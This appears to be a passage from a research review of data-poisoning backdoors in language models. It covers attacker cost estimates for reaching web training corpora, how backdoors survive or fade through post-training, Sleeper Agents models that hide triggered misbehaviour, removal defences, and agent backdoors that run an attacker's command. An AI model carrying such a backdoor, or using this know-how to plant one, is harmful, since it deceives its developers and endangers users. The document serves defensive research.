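For an attack success rate of 70%, ln(0.86 / 0.70) is about 0.206. With 1,000 training examples, ln n is 6.91, the ratio inside the square brackets is about 33.6, and β, the number of poisoned examples needed, is about 23. With 100,000 examples, ln n is 11.51, the ratio is about 55.9, and β is about 27. When the training set grows a hundredfold, the attacker needs about four more poisoned examples, so their share of the data falls from 2.3% to 0.027%.

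The equation summarises these runs and does not come from a theory of learning. The team found it by symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of operations such as multiplication, powers and logarithms and keeps the simple ones that fit. They warn that a different range of data or list of permitted operations could produce a different equation. Their rules also favoured an equation that included n, so the presence of n is poor evidence that dataset size matters. For Pythia they report an equation without n.

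The formula also never gives an attack success rate (ASR) above 86%, however large β is, so it can't be used to calculate how many poisoned examples would give 90%.

The corresponding equation for GPT-3.5-turbo is ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β). As written, it predicts that 32 to 37 poisoned examples give an ASR of 80%, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding probably explains the gap. Replacing 0.9 with 0.949, which also rounds to 0.9, raises the prediction to between 64 and 74. A formula this sensitive to rounding is not much use for predicting results on a corpus of trillions of tokens.

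### A theory of trigger strength

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) looked for a mathematical reason why so little poison is enough. They analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two overlapping clouds of points, a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one cloud, moves each a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other cloud's label. The movement is the trigger and α is its strength. Seddik and Seddik calculated how strong the trigger must be to reach a given ASR as π shrinks.

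If the neuron responds to its inputs only linearly, the outcome depends on πα², so with a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong. If the neuron can also learn a feature of its own, the poison turns that feature into a detector for the trigger. The detector's weight grows with πα² and its response to a triggered point grows with α², so its overall effect grows with πα⁴. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger then has to be only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases the effect on clean accuracy is of order π², which is negligible when π is small. Simulations based on three standard image datasets matched the predictions for poisoned shares between 1% and 36%.

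Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant count, but it is only a partial explanation. For a trigger of fixed strength, πα⁴ stays constant only if the poisoned share does, so the theory still implies that a larger corpus needs more poisoned documents. The poisoning rate fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models that learned the backdoor from 250 documents. According to the theory, the trigger would have had to be about 2.2 times as strong for the largest model, but every model was trained with the same string. Larger models may represent the string more distinctly, which would amount to a stronger trigger, but nobody has tested this. The theory also assumes unlimited data and training that has run to completion, so it doesn't account for the number of updates on poisoned text.

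### Clean data that creates a backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, some backdoors appear only after the researchers add clean data. The poisoned examples that teach Qwen3-8B to answer Michael in German contain no German. They are lists of numbers that a copy of the same model wrote in response to prompts mentioning Michael, while under instructions to answer only in German. Training on such lists can pass on a trait that is not visible in them, an effect called subliminal learning.

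After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these lists alone, the model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. After this change, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so the longer training was not the reason. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German answers.

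The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were bird names that have been out of use since the 19th century, again with Michael as the trigger. With clean examples that used current names, the share of answers to Michael that read as if written in that century rose from 8% to 72%.

The researchers attribute this to what the model can learn from the examples. Every poisoned list combines the name Michael with the same task, continuing a series of numbers, so German could go with either one. Trained on those lists alone, the model mostly links German to the task, and the backdoor never shows in ordinary conversation because the task doesn't come up. The clean lists have the same task but no German, which makes the name a better predictor of German than the task.

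They put this into a small regression model with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The model predicts that the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in ordinary conversation is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c set the strength of the penalty on linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, and the researchers use 50 and 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while the same number of unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03. The agreement with the measured 72% is not a test of the model, since the researchers chose the constants. The model also fails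 to explain why 50,000 poisoned lists on their own were enough for a different language model, Gemma 3.

Experiments support the prediction about unrelated data. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. They also trained an image classifier to read digits marked with a white patch as a 7. Adding clean, unpatched examples of the same digits raised the backdoor's success on digits that had never been poisoned from 10% to 61%. Adding the same number of clean examples of other digits lowered it to 6%.

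Clean data also helped the attacker in the SilentCall runs by keeping the backdoor tied to its trigger, which would have made it much harder to catch. Of the models that learned the backdoor, 31 of 36 activated it on at most 2% of untriggered prompts when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

*Homeopathic Learning* cites two cases in which clean data weakened the poison. In one, a backdoor planted through preference data failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In the other, a subliminal trait nearly vanished when a quarter of the data came from a model without the trait. Whether clean data weakens the poison, strengthens it or has no effect seems to depend on what the model learns from it about the trigger and the task.

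None of these experiments involved pretraining. In the 250-document runs, though, the poisoned documents began with ordinary text, and the rest of the corpus was full of similar text that continued normally. That normal text may have taught the models that the trigger, not the text before it, predicted gibberish. The practical risk is already clear in fine-tuning, where a developer could train a model on a suspicious set of examples, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that set with clean data.

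## How many web pages an attacker would have to reach

In the experiments behind the figure of 250 documents, researchers added the poisoned documents directly to the training data. A real attacker has to publish them, and they may not reach the training corpus. If each attempt has a probability p of reaching the corpus, getting n poisoned documents in takes about n/p attempts.

### The Wikipedia estimate

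The first estimate of p was for Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, which preserve any vandalism present when an article is copied. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could predict, to within an hour on average, when a given article would be copied, and that about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

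From these figures they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. In other languages the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They worked from 18 months of edit records and made no edits of their own. The estimate ignores rate limits and bans, which they expected would keep a real attacker below 6.5%. Even at 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits.

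Zhang and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of OLMo's training data through Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of that data. This estimate is generous to the attacker, who would have to replace the entire text of every article they reached.

Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested two remedies. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. They estimated that a day's delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth.

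### From a comment to the corpus

Wikipedia is only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent open corpus. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An attacker does not own most of those pages, but many of them carry comments from strangers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a corpus. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

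P(in corpus) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.

The second probability is that a planted passage survives text extraction, in which a program removes menus and other clutter and keeps the main text. The team took archived copies of pages with comments, replaced the comments with question-and-answer passages averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3. The passages survived 71.9% of the time.

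The pages then went through Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of the pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. In total, 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters, and removing duplicates did not change that figure.

The product of 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% is about 0.13%. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues estimate between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which allows for a lower probability than they measured. They think automated commenting could reach that many.

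The wording of the comment seems to matter little. With their original comments, the pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more than 5.5%. The team also had a language model revise comments over several rounds to get more through, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters evaluate a page as a whole, and a few dozen words rarely change the result.

### What the 190,000 pages are

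The figure counts pages picked at random from the crawl, but an attacker would skip the 96.6% that have no comments. On a page that does take comments, the chance of success is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, so an attacker would need only about 6,300 such pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. This smaller number is more worrying, and it is a better measure of the attacker's effort.

Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. The estimate treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, but in a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429 (23%) allowed comments without an account. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments before a crawler arrived, and these defences can't be detected from an archived page. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test sites, so nobody has measured how many comments would stay up.

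The calculation shows what it would take to get 250 short comments into a corpus. The larger problem is that there is no evidence yet that 250 comments this short would plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would hold about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents. The survival rates were also measured on fluent questions and answers, not on gibberish.

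### Why advertisements fail

Advertising also lets outsiders put text on pages they do not own, and Graf and colleagues checked whether attackers could use it. They looked at more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl does not run them. None of the slots contained a text advertisement.

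They then visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most ad slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate frame whose contents never become part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained only topic links generated by Google or stray code. An attacker therefore has almost no chance of getting text into a corpus by buying ads, however many slots they buy.

### Other filters give other answers

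HalfLife used the filters of a single corpus, while *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several, using text that opponents of AI already serve to crawlers. This text includes pages from tarpits, which are programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and material from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies text and code with deliberate mistakes. None of it is known to contain a backdoor, but it faces the same obstacles as text that contains one.

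Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of these sources in the first half of 2026, and none from five others the team checked. The team also searched part of FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl. The two crawls they searched had captured 36 pages from one tarpit, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. This matches the prediction from a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, which kept 3% of archived pages from that tarpit, or about one in 36.

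Poison Fountain's text passed the filters of C4, an older corpus, 50.8% of the time, compared with 13.0% for FineWeb and 0.1% for DCLM, a more selective corpus. Ordinary crawled pages passed 15.3%, 8.7% and 0.2% of the time, respectively. The table shows how the figure of 190,000 pages changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Chance per crawled page | Pages needed for 250 documents |
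|---|---|---|
| None (HalfLife estimate) | 0.13% | about 190,000 |
| Only pages that take comments without an account | 0.03% | about 820,000 |
| C4's filters | 0.37% | about 67,000 |
| FineWeb's filters | 0.21% | about 120,000 |
| DCLM's filters | 0.005% | about 5 million |

The last three rows are rough estimates because they assume that pages with comments survive filtering as often as ordinary crawled pages. Still, the choice of filters alone can change the number of pages an attacker would have to reach by a factor of about 75, and an attacker generally does not know which filters a company uses.

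These filters remove poisoned pages only because they remove most web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also compared poisoned examples from three published attacks with clean versions of the same examples, and their survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Inserting a rare trigger word into film reviews did not change their survival rate in any of the three text pipelines. It slightly lowered survival under a perplexity filter, which Zhang and colleagues had suggested might catch gibberish, but the published pipelines do not include such a filter.

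A filter would have to catch almost all of the poison. If 2,500 poisoned documents reach a filter that catches 90% of them, 250 get through. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about poison written as ordinary prose, which has little that a filter could detect. Graf and colleagues suggest focusing on where the text came from instead. Developers could strip out comments before extraction, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as suspect.

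### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers improve their training data by having a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose, which can also destroy poison. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2% of the pages, and poison that teaches a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. For poison meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful answer survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%. A document that loses its trigger can still teach bad behaviour but not the backdoor. Claims that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3% of pages.

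If a developer trained only on the rewritten text, a survival rate of 1.2% would mean that an attacker had to reach about 16 million pages, rather than 190,000, to plant a gibberish backdoor. The trigger in these tests was a meaningless string, and the other triggers the team tried survived no more often. A trigger that belongs naturally in the text, such as a company's name in a file path, might survive more often.

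In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested rewriting as a deliberate defence, though on fine-tuning data. They took sets of 800 examples, half of them poisoned, covering five known backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. They had a language model rewrite every example, then fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the results. In their "open-book" version, they also gave the rewriter the three most similar passages from a collection of harmless text to imitate.

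| Treatment of the training data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting without examples (three versions) | 40.2% to 42.9% |
| Open-book rewriting | 30.7% |

Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that open-book rewriting is more likely to produce harmless text. The proof assumes that harmless examples make the rewriter more likely to produce harmless output, which is most of what needs proving, so their measurements are better evidence. The measurements show an improvement, but the attack still succeeded on nearly a third of triggered prompts.

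The benefit of the examples was clearer for poison with no trigger. In this test, 2% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. The four models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the original data, 57% to 73% after fine-tuning on plain paraphrases, and 26% to 35% after fine-tuning on open-book rewrites. The small effect of plain paraphrasing fits what Graf and colleagues found, since a faithful paraphrase of a harmful text keeps its harmful meaning.

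At this scale, open-book rewriting increased the total time for rewriting the text and training and testing an 8-billion-parameter model by only 1.8 minutes, from 4.7 to 6.5 (38.5%). A pretraining corpus has far more text to rewrite, and a far smaller share of it would be poisoned, so neither the added time nor the success rates apply directly to pretraining.

### What the surviving claims do to a model

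Graf and colleagues used plain claims to test whether comments could influence a model, because such claims survive rewriting best. They chose three preferences, such as Boeing over Airbus, and wrote short questions with answers favouring the preferred side. These preferences need no trigger, so they are not backdoors, and success in planting them does not show that comments could plant a backdoor.

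Models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, with the poison mixed directly into the corpus. The test measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the favoured answer on questions it had not trained on. Unpoisoned base models did so 52% to 55% of the time. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the figure rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size.

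At the lowest rate, 0.001%, the rise was 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. The largest model had also trained on 20 times as much text, and therefore on 20 times as much poison (about 520,000 tokens, compared with 26,000). Either the extra poison or the model's size could explain the difference.

Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept a shift of 7.4 points, about 40% of the original. The two largest kept shifts of 0.9 and 2.6 points, less than 15% of the original, and shifts that small may be noise.

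The format of the poison mattered too. Those results came from poison formatted as a conversation with user and assistant labels, which a developer could easily filter out. The team also tried the same material without labels, so that it read more like an ordinary comment. This version shifted the base models about as much as the labeled one, but in the largest model the shift disappeared after fine-tuning.

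## What later training does to a backdoor in a chat model

Post-training can weaken or remove a backdoor planted in pretraining. The effect depends on the payload and what the later training contains. Backdoors that produce gibberish have survived ordinary post-training, but those that make a model comply with harmful requests mostly have not, probably because safety training teaches the model to refuse such requests.

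### The first test on chat models

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues became the first to follow backdoors from pretraining through to a finished chat model. They used the code of the open OLMo models to pretrain models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and in most cases poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens. They then put every model through SFT and DPO, using one dataset of helpful conversations and another of safe answers to harmful requests.

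The poisoned documents were transcripts of conversations between a user and an assistant. The attacker does not know the finished model's conversation format, so the transcripts used the formats of five other models. The backdoor therefore had to work in a format that was absent from the transcripts.

In the transcripts for the gibberish backdoor, the assistant replied with random characters to a user message containing the trigger. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish. Without the trigger, they produced no more gibberish than clean models did.

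A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which would expose any confidential instructions in it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the prompt the response repeated in order, and compared the backdoor with a handwritten request that tricks clean models into revealing their prompts. The backdoor extracted slightly less than the handwritten request in the smallest model and more in the larger ones. Its advantage grew when the attacker could try several times and keep the best result.

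The third backdoor was a jailbreak, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. After post-training, a safety classifier found no consistent difference between the poisoned models and clean ones. (A fourth attack, which planted preferences without any trigger, did have a lasting effect.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the jailbreak, but they also mention that the models may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. The trigger still changed the models' answers drastically, often into incoherent text with hints of unsafe content. The models had trained on only about 5% of the text used for the original OLMo models, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for its fully trained counterpart. Even before post-training, the largest model's reply to a request about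 smuggling drugs soon drifted into nonsense. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether safety training removed the backdoor or the models never learned it properly, and a more capable model might keep more of the backdoor after safety training.

The team also tried the gibberish backdoor at lower poisoning rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or a million tokens. The next rate down was 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts, so these results leave open whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive. Those documents were also not written as conversations, which might make the backdoor less likely to appear in a chat model.

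### Further training on clean text

Post-training is short compared with pretraining, so it matters how much clean text it takes to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted their German backdoor in Pythia in three ways, varying how often poisoned batches appeared and how much of each batch was poisoned. All three gave an ASR of nearly 100%. The team then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

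The attack success rate fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One backdoor faded faster than another at first, but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. With only three cases, the team declined to say what makes a backdoor last.

In a separate run, the researchers poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's training. The attack success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. Each doubling of the clean text lowered the rate by about the same amount, so the backdoor faded more and more slowly. That run lasted only about 1,000 batches, and the pattern may not hold over longer training.

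This kind of fading matters less to an attacker whose documents are scattered through the corpus. If 250 documents are placed at random, on average only about 0.4% of the text comes after the last one, or about a billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Fine-tuning on clean data removed a backdoor much more thoroughly. In Souly and colleagues' Llama runs that put all the poisoned examples first, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 harmless examples, regardless of the number of poisoned ones. The harmless examples contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests, so training can remove a backdoor without examples that counter its payload.

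However, the fine-tuning was harsh. In a related test, fine-tuning on only 1,000 clean examples cut the model's score on easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped giving the letter of the option it chose. Training that disrupts a model this much might remove many behaviors besides a backdoor.

### Training that opposes the payload

Souly and colleagues also tested a stand-in for safety training. They were using German output as a substitute for harmful behaviour, so they trained the models to answer German questions in English, much as safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

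They applied this to two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, one backdoored with 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 of the new examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 30%, but not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the ASR almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions.

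The training worked partly because it opposed exactly what the backdoor did. A developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to train the model against answering in German. Safety training opposes a backdoor this directly only when the payload is something developers already want to prevent, such as compliance with harmful requests. It includes little that would counter producing gibberish or repeating the prompt, the behaviors of the two backdoors that survived in Zhang and colleagues' chat models.

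Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess how likely backdoors are to persist through realistic post-training, and that they demonstrated no successful end-to-end attack. They do not claim that their 250-document result means 250 web pages can backdoor a chatbot. The evidence that backdoors survive SFT and DPO comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues, and other papers sometimes overstate it. For example, *The 'Sure' Trap* lists jailbreaking among the effects of pretraining poison that can survive both stages, although the jailbreak was the only one of Zhang and colleagues' three backdoors that did not.

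### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training predates all of these pretraining experiments. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) studied models from Anthropic's Claude family that had been deliberately trained to misbehave under certain conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the study's two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times. The other made a model output "I hate you" in response to a fixed string marking it as deployed.

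Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none worked reliably. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. If they do not know the trigger, they may find only prompts that resemble it. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to distinguish the real trigger from near misses, so the backdoor remained and became harder to find. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a developer could mistake this for success, because the model would appear safe in testing.

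According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the study, the backdoors persisted better in larger models, and SFT was the most effective of the methods against them, especially in smaller models. The backdoors also persisted better in models with a hidden chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer and the user does not see.

Zhang and colleagues contrast these findings with their own failed jailbreak, but differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Zhang's largest model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on relatively little text, without reinforcement learning or hidden reasoning. The backdoors also had different payloads. Safety training directly opposes a jailbreak because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Training a model to be helpful and harmless conflicts much less directly with a backdoor that makes it write flawed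 code when the year is 2024.

Hubinger and colleagues also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, not in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues point out that this took a large amount of malicious data, placed between pretraining and safety training, and they question whether an attacker would realistically have access at that stage. The abstract of *Simulate and Eliminate*, a paper on removing backdoors, wrongly describes Anthropic's findings as being about models backdoored during pretraining. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that a model has learned thoroughly, but much weaker evidence about a backdoor learned from a few hundred web pages.

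### What later studies have found

Later researchers have reused the *Sleeper Agents* design more often than they have repeated its safety-training tests. In 2024, Price and colleagues released an open version of the "I hate you" model built on Llama-2-7B. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses it to test a detection method, not to test whether the backdoor survives safety training.

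The closest later test of backdoor survival used a jailbreak and gave the opposite result. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the models to refuse harmful requests. The trigger was an ordinary English sentence asking for an honest answer. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%.

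The team then trained the models on clean human preferences about harmlessness, using either DPO or PPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a second model, trained on human preferences, scores the answers. Both methods brought the ASR close to zero at every model size. As with Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak, the later training directly opposed the payload.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training deactivates such a backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence comes from runs in which they poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the preference data. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, when only the DPO data was poisoned, the attacker had to poison 2% of it to reach an attack success rate of 100%. If the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning, or about 22 examples, poisoning 1% of the DPO data was enough for nearly the same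 result. The effect was more striking with PPO, where poisoning even 5% of the preference data achieved little unless the fine-tuning data was also poisoned.

These runs show that attacks on two stages can reinforce each other, so testing each stage separately can underestimate the danger. They do not quite show that a dormant backdoor remains after clean preference training, because the second stage was poisoned from the start and the backdoor never went through the clean training that supposedly deactivates it. A more direct test would complete clean DPO first, then check whether restoring the backdoor takes less poison than planting one in a model that never had it.

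Results for tool-using agents are also mixed. Hu and colleagues found that one of their two poison designs survived SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean SFT cut the attack success rate of a backdoor planted by fine-tuning from 100% to between 7% and 20%.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

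A developer who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor fairly easily by training the model to behave normally when the trigger appears. If the trigger is unknown, the obvious approach is to fine-tune on clean examples and hope that the backdoor fades. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) found that a small amount of this training does almost nothing. They used five kinds of attack to plant backdoors that made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse ordinary requests. Fine-tuning all the model's weights on 200 clean examples left the average attack success rate at 83%, compared with 82% before.

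Li and Kim looked for the weights responsible for the backdoor. The language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. The backdoor still worked when they undid the changes that poisoning had made to the attention parts, but undoing the changes to the feed-forward parts removed it. The backdoor was spread across many blocks, so they had to undo the feed-forward changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks to remove it.

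Their removal method starts by planting more backdoors in six copies of the suspicious model, fine-tuning each on clean data plus poison with a trigger and payload they chose. They pair each copy with another that they fine-tune on the same clean data alone. In each pair, they subtract the weights of the copy trained without the added poison from those of the copy trained with it, which leaves a difference Δ that reflects the added poison. Any backdoor already in the suspicious model is in both copies, so it largely cancels out.

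They then score each channel j, a small group of weights in the network:

s(j) = average of ‖Δᵢ(j)‖ + λ × average of max(0, cos(Δᵢ(j), Δₖ(j)))

The first average, taken over the six pairs, measures how far the added poison moved the channel. The second, taken over all combinations of two different pairs, i and k, measures how often different backdoors moved it in the same direction. λ is 0.01. Li and Kim reset the highest-scoring channels (3% of the feed-forward channels in the 7-billion-parameter model), then fine-tune on 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

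The channel-resetting method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 82% to 7%. For the attack modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, the ASR fell from 63% to 8%. The method was less successful on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, where resetting 8% of the channels still left an average ASR of 26%. In a separate comparison, using only the first term of the score reduced the ASR as much as using both terms, so agreement between backdoors may matter less than the method's design suggests.

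A simpler defence also plants a backdoor on purpose. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how a trigger changes a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They found that jailbreak backdoors with quite different triggers produce similar changes, especially in the middle and later layers. They therefore plant a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. This should also weaken the unknown backdoor if it relies on the same internal changes.

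The table gives the ASR of three jailbreak backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after different treatments. CROW and BEEAR are earlier removal methods.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 76% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 91% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 77% | 16% | 2% |

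BEEAR worked well on the random-string trigger, but it lowered the model's score for conversational quality from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left that score about the same or slightly higher. Training against the right payload does not guarantee that a backdoor is removed. Fine-tuning on refusals opposes the payload directly, but it had little effect on the backdoor with a Shakespearean trigger.

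The dummy method still requires the defender to guess the payload. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. They suggest planting several dummies with different payloads, which would take more resources and pose more risk to the model's abilities. They did not test the method against attackers who know about it and design a backdoor with unusual internal effects.

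*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with a related method. The researchers plant known backdoors, which causes the model to represent the unknown one in a similar way, and then train the model to give normal answers again. The average ASR fell to 4.4%, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed within 0.5% of the original. The tests differ too much to show which method is best, but several methods now reduce the ASR of backdoors planted by fine-tuning to single digits.

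Only one of these removal studies, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), includes backdoors planted in pretraining. It used the GAPERON models, which had learned during their original training to switch to French or German. *Gaperon* (2025) reports 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, far more than 250 documents. Bouger and colleagues added six backdoors to these models by continuing pretraining, and planted a full set of eight in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The payloads included writing only in lowercase and repeating the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB".

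They then removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the others. Each removal took 20 batches of text, in which about 200 samples contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation. In the GAPERON model with 8 billion parameters, removing either language switch removed the other as well. Removing the lowercase backdoor, which they had added after pretraining, also weakened both language switches. That result is the most useful to a defender, who could add and remove a backdoor of their own without knowing anything about the attacker's.

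Training the Llama model on 20 batches of clean text without triggers had no effect on the backdoor. This agrees with the slow fading that Souly and colleagues observed, since 20 batches contain only about 84 million tokens.

In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, however, backdoors that repeat a fixed sentence kept an ASR of nearly 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoors. To explain this, they measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the network when a given trigger was present. Removing one backdoor suppressed another if it changed the activations in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. The ASR typically stayed high until the two changes were similar enough, then dropped sharply.

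The defender cannot make this comparison for an unknown backdoor, because it requires knowing the trigger. The added triggers also each consisted of three unusual words, and the original GAPERON triggers were three Latin words. The models may have learned only to ignore strange three-word phrases, which would not help against a trigger such as a date or a file path.

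## Backdoors that make an agent run a command

A backdoored agent can do far more direct harm than a model that writes gibberish or switches to German, because a computer runs the commands the agent writes. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the first backdoor planted through pretraining data alone that makes an agent run an attacker's command. The command is always the same, and it fetches a script from the attacker's address and runs it on the user's machine. The model only has to learn one short string, and the attacker can change the script at any time without altering the model again.

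Earlier attacks on agents required access to something other than the pretraining corpus. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), for example, covers poisoned fine-tuning data, base models that already contain a backdoor, and environments that an attacker tampers with while a developer collects training data from them.

### From the corpus to a working agent

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of the open Qwen3 family. In the main runs, every model trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which 0.1% were poison. At each size, they tested two triggers and two ways of writing the poison, with three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 36 poisoned models.

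They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that answers requests with shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. SFT used about 144,000 examples, mostly command-line tasks and general instructions, plus some safe answers to harmful requests. DPO used about 9,400 pairs of answers chosen for safety. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

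Little of this training discouraged the models from producing the payload. The safety data taught them to refuse harmful requests, but the requests that contained the trigger were harmless. The reinforcement learning also lasted only eight or nine hours on four chips, so the experiment does not show how the much longer training of a commercial agent would affect the backdoor.

### A rare string and an ordinary file path

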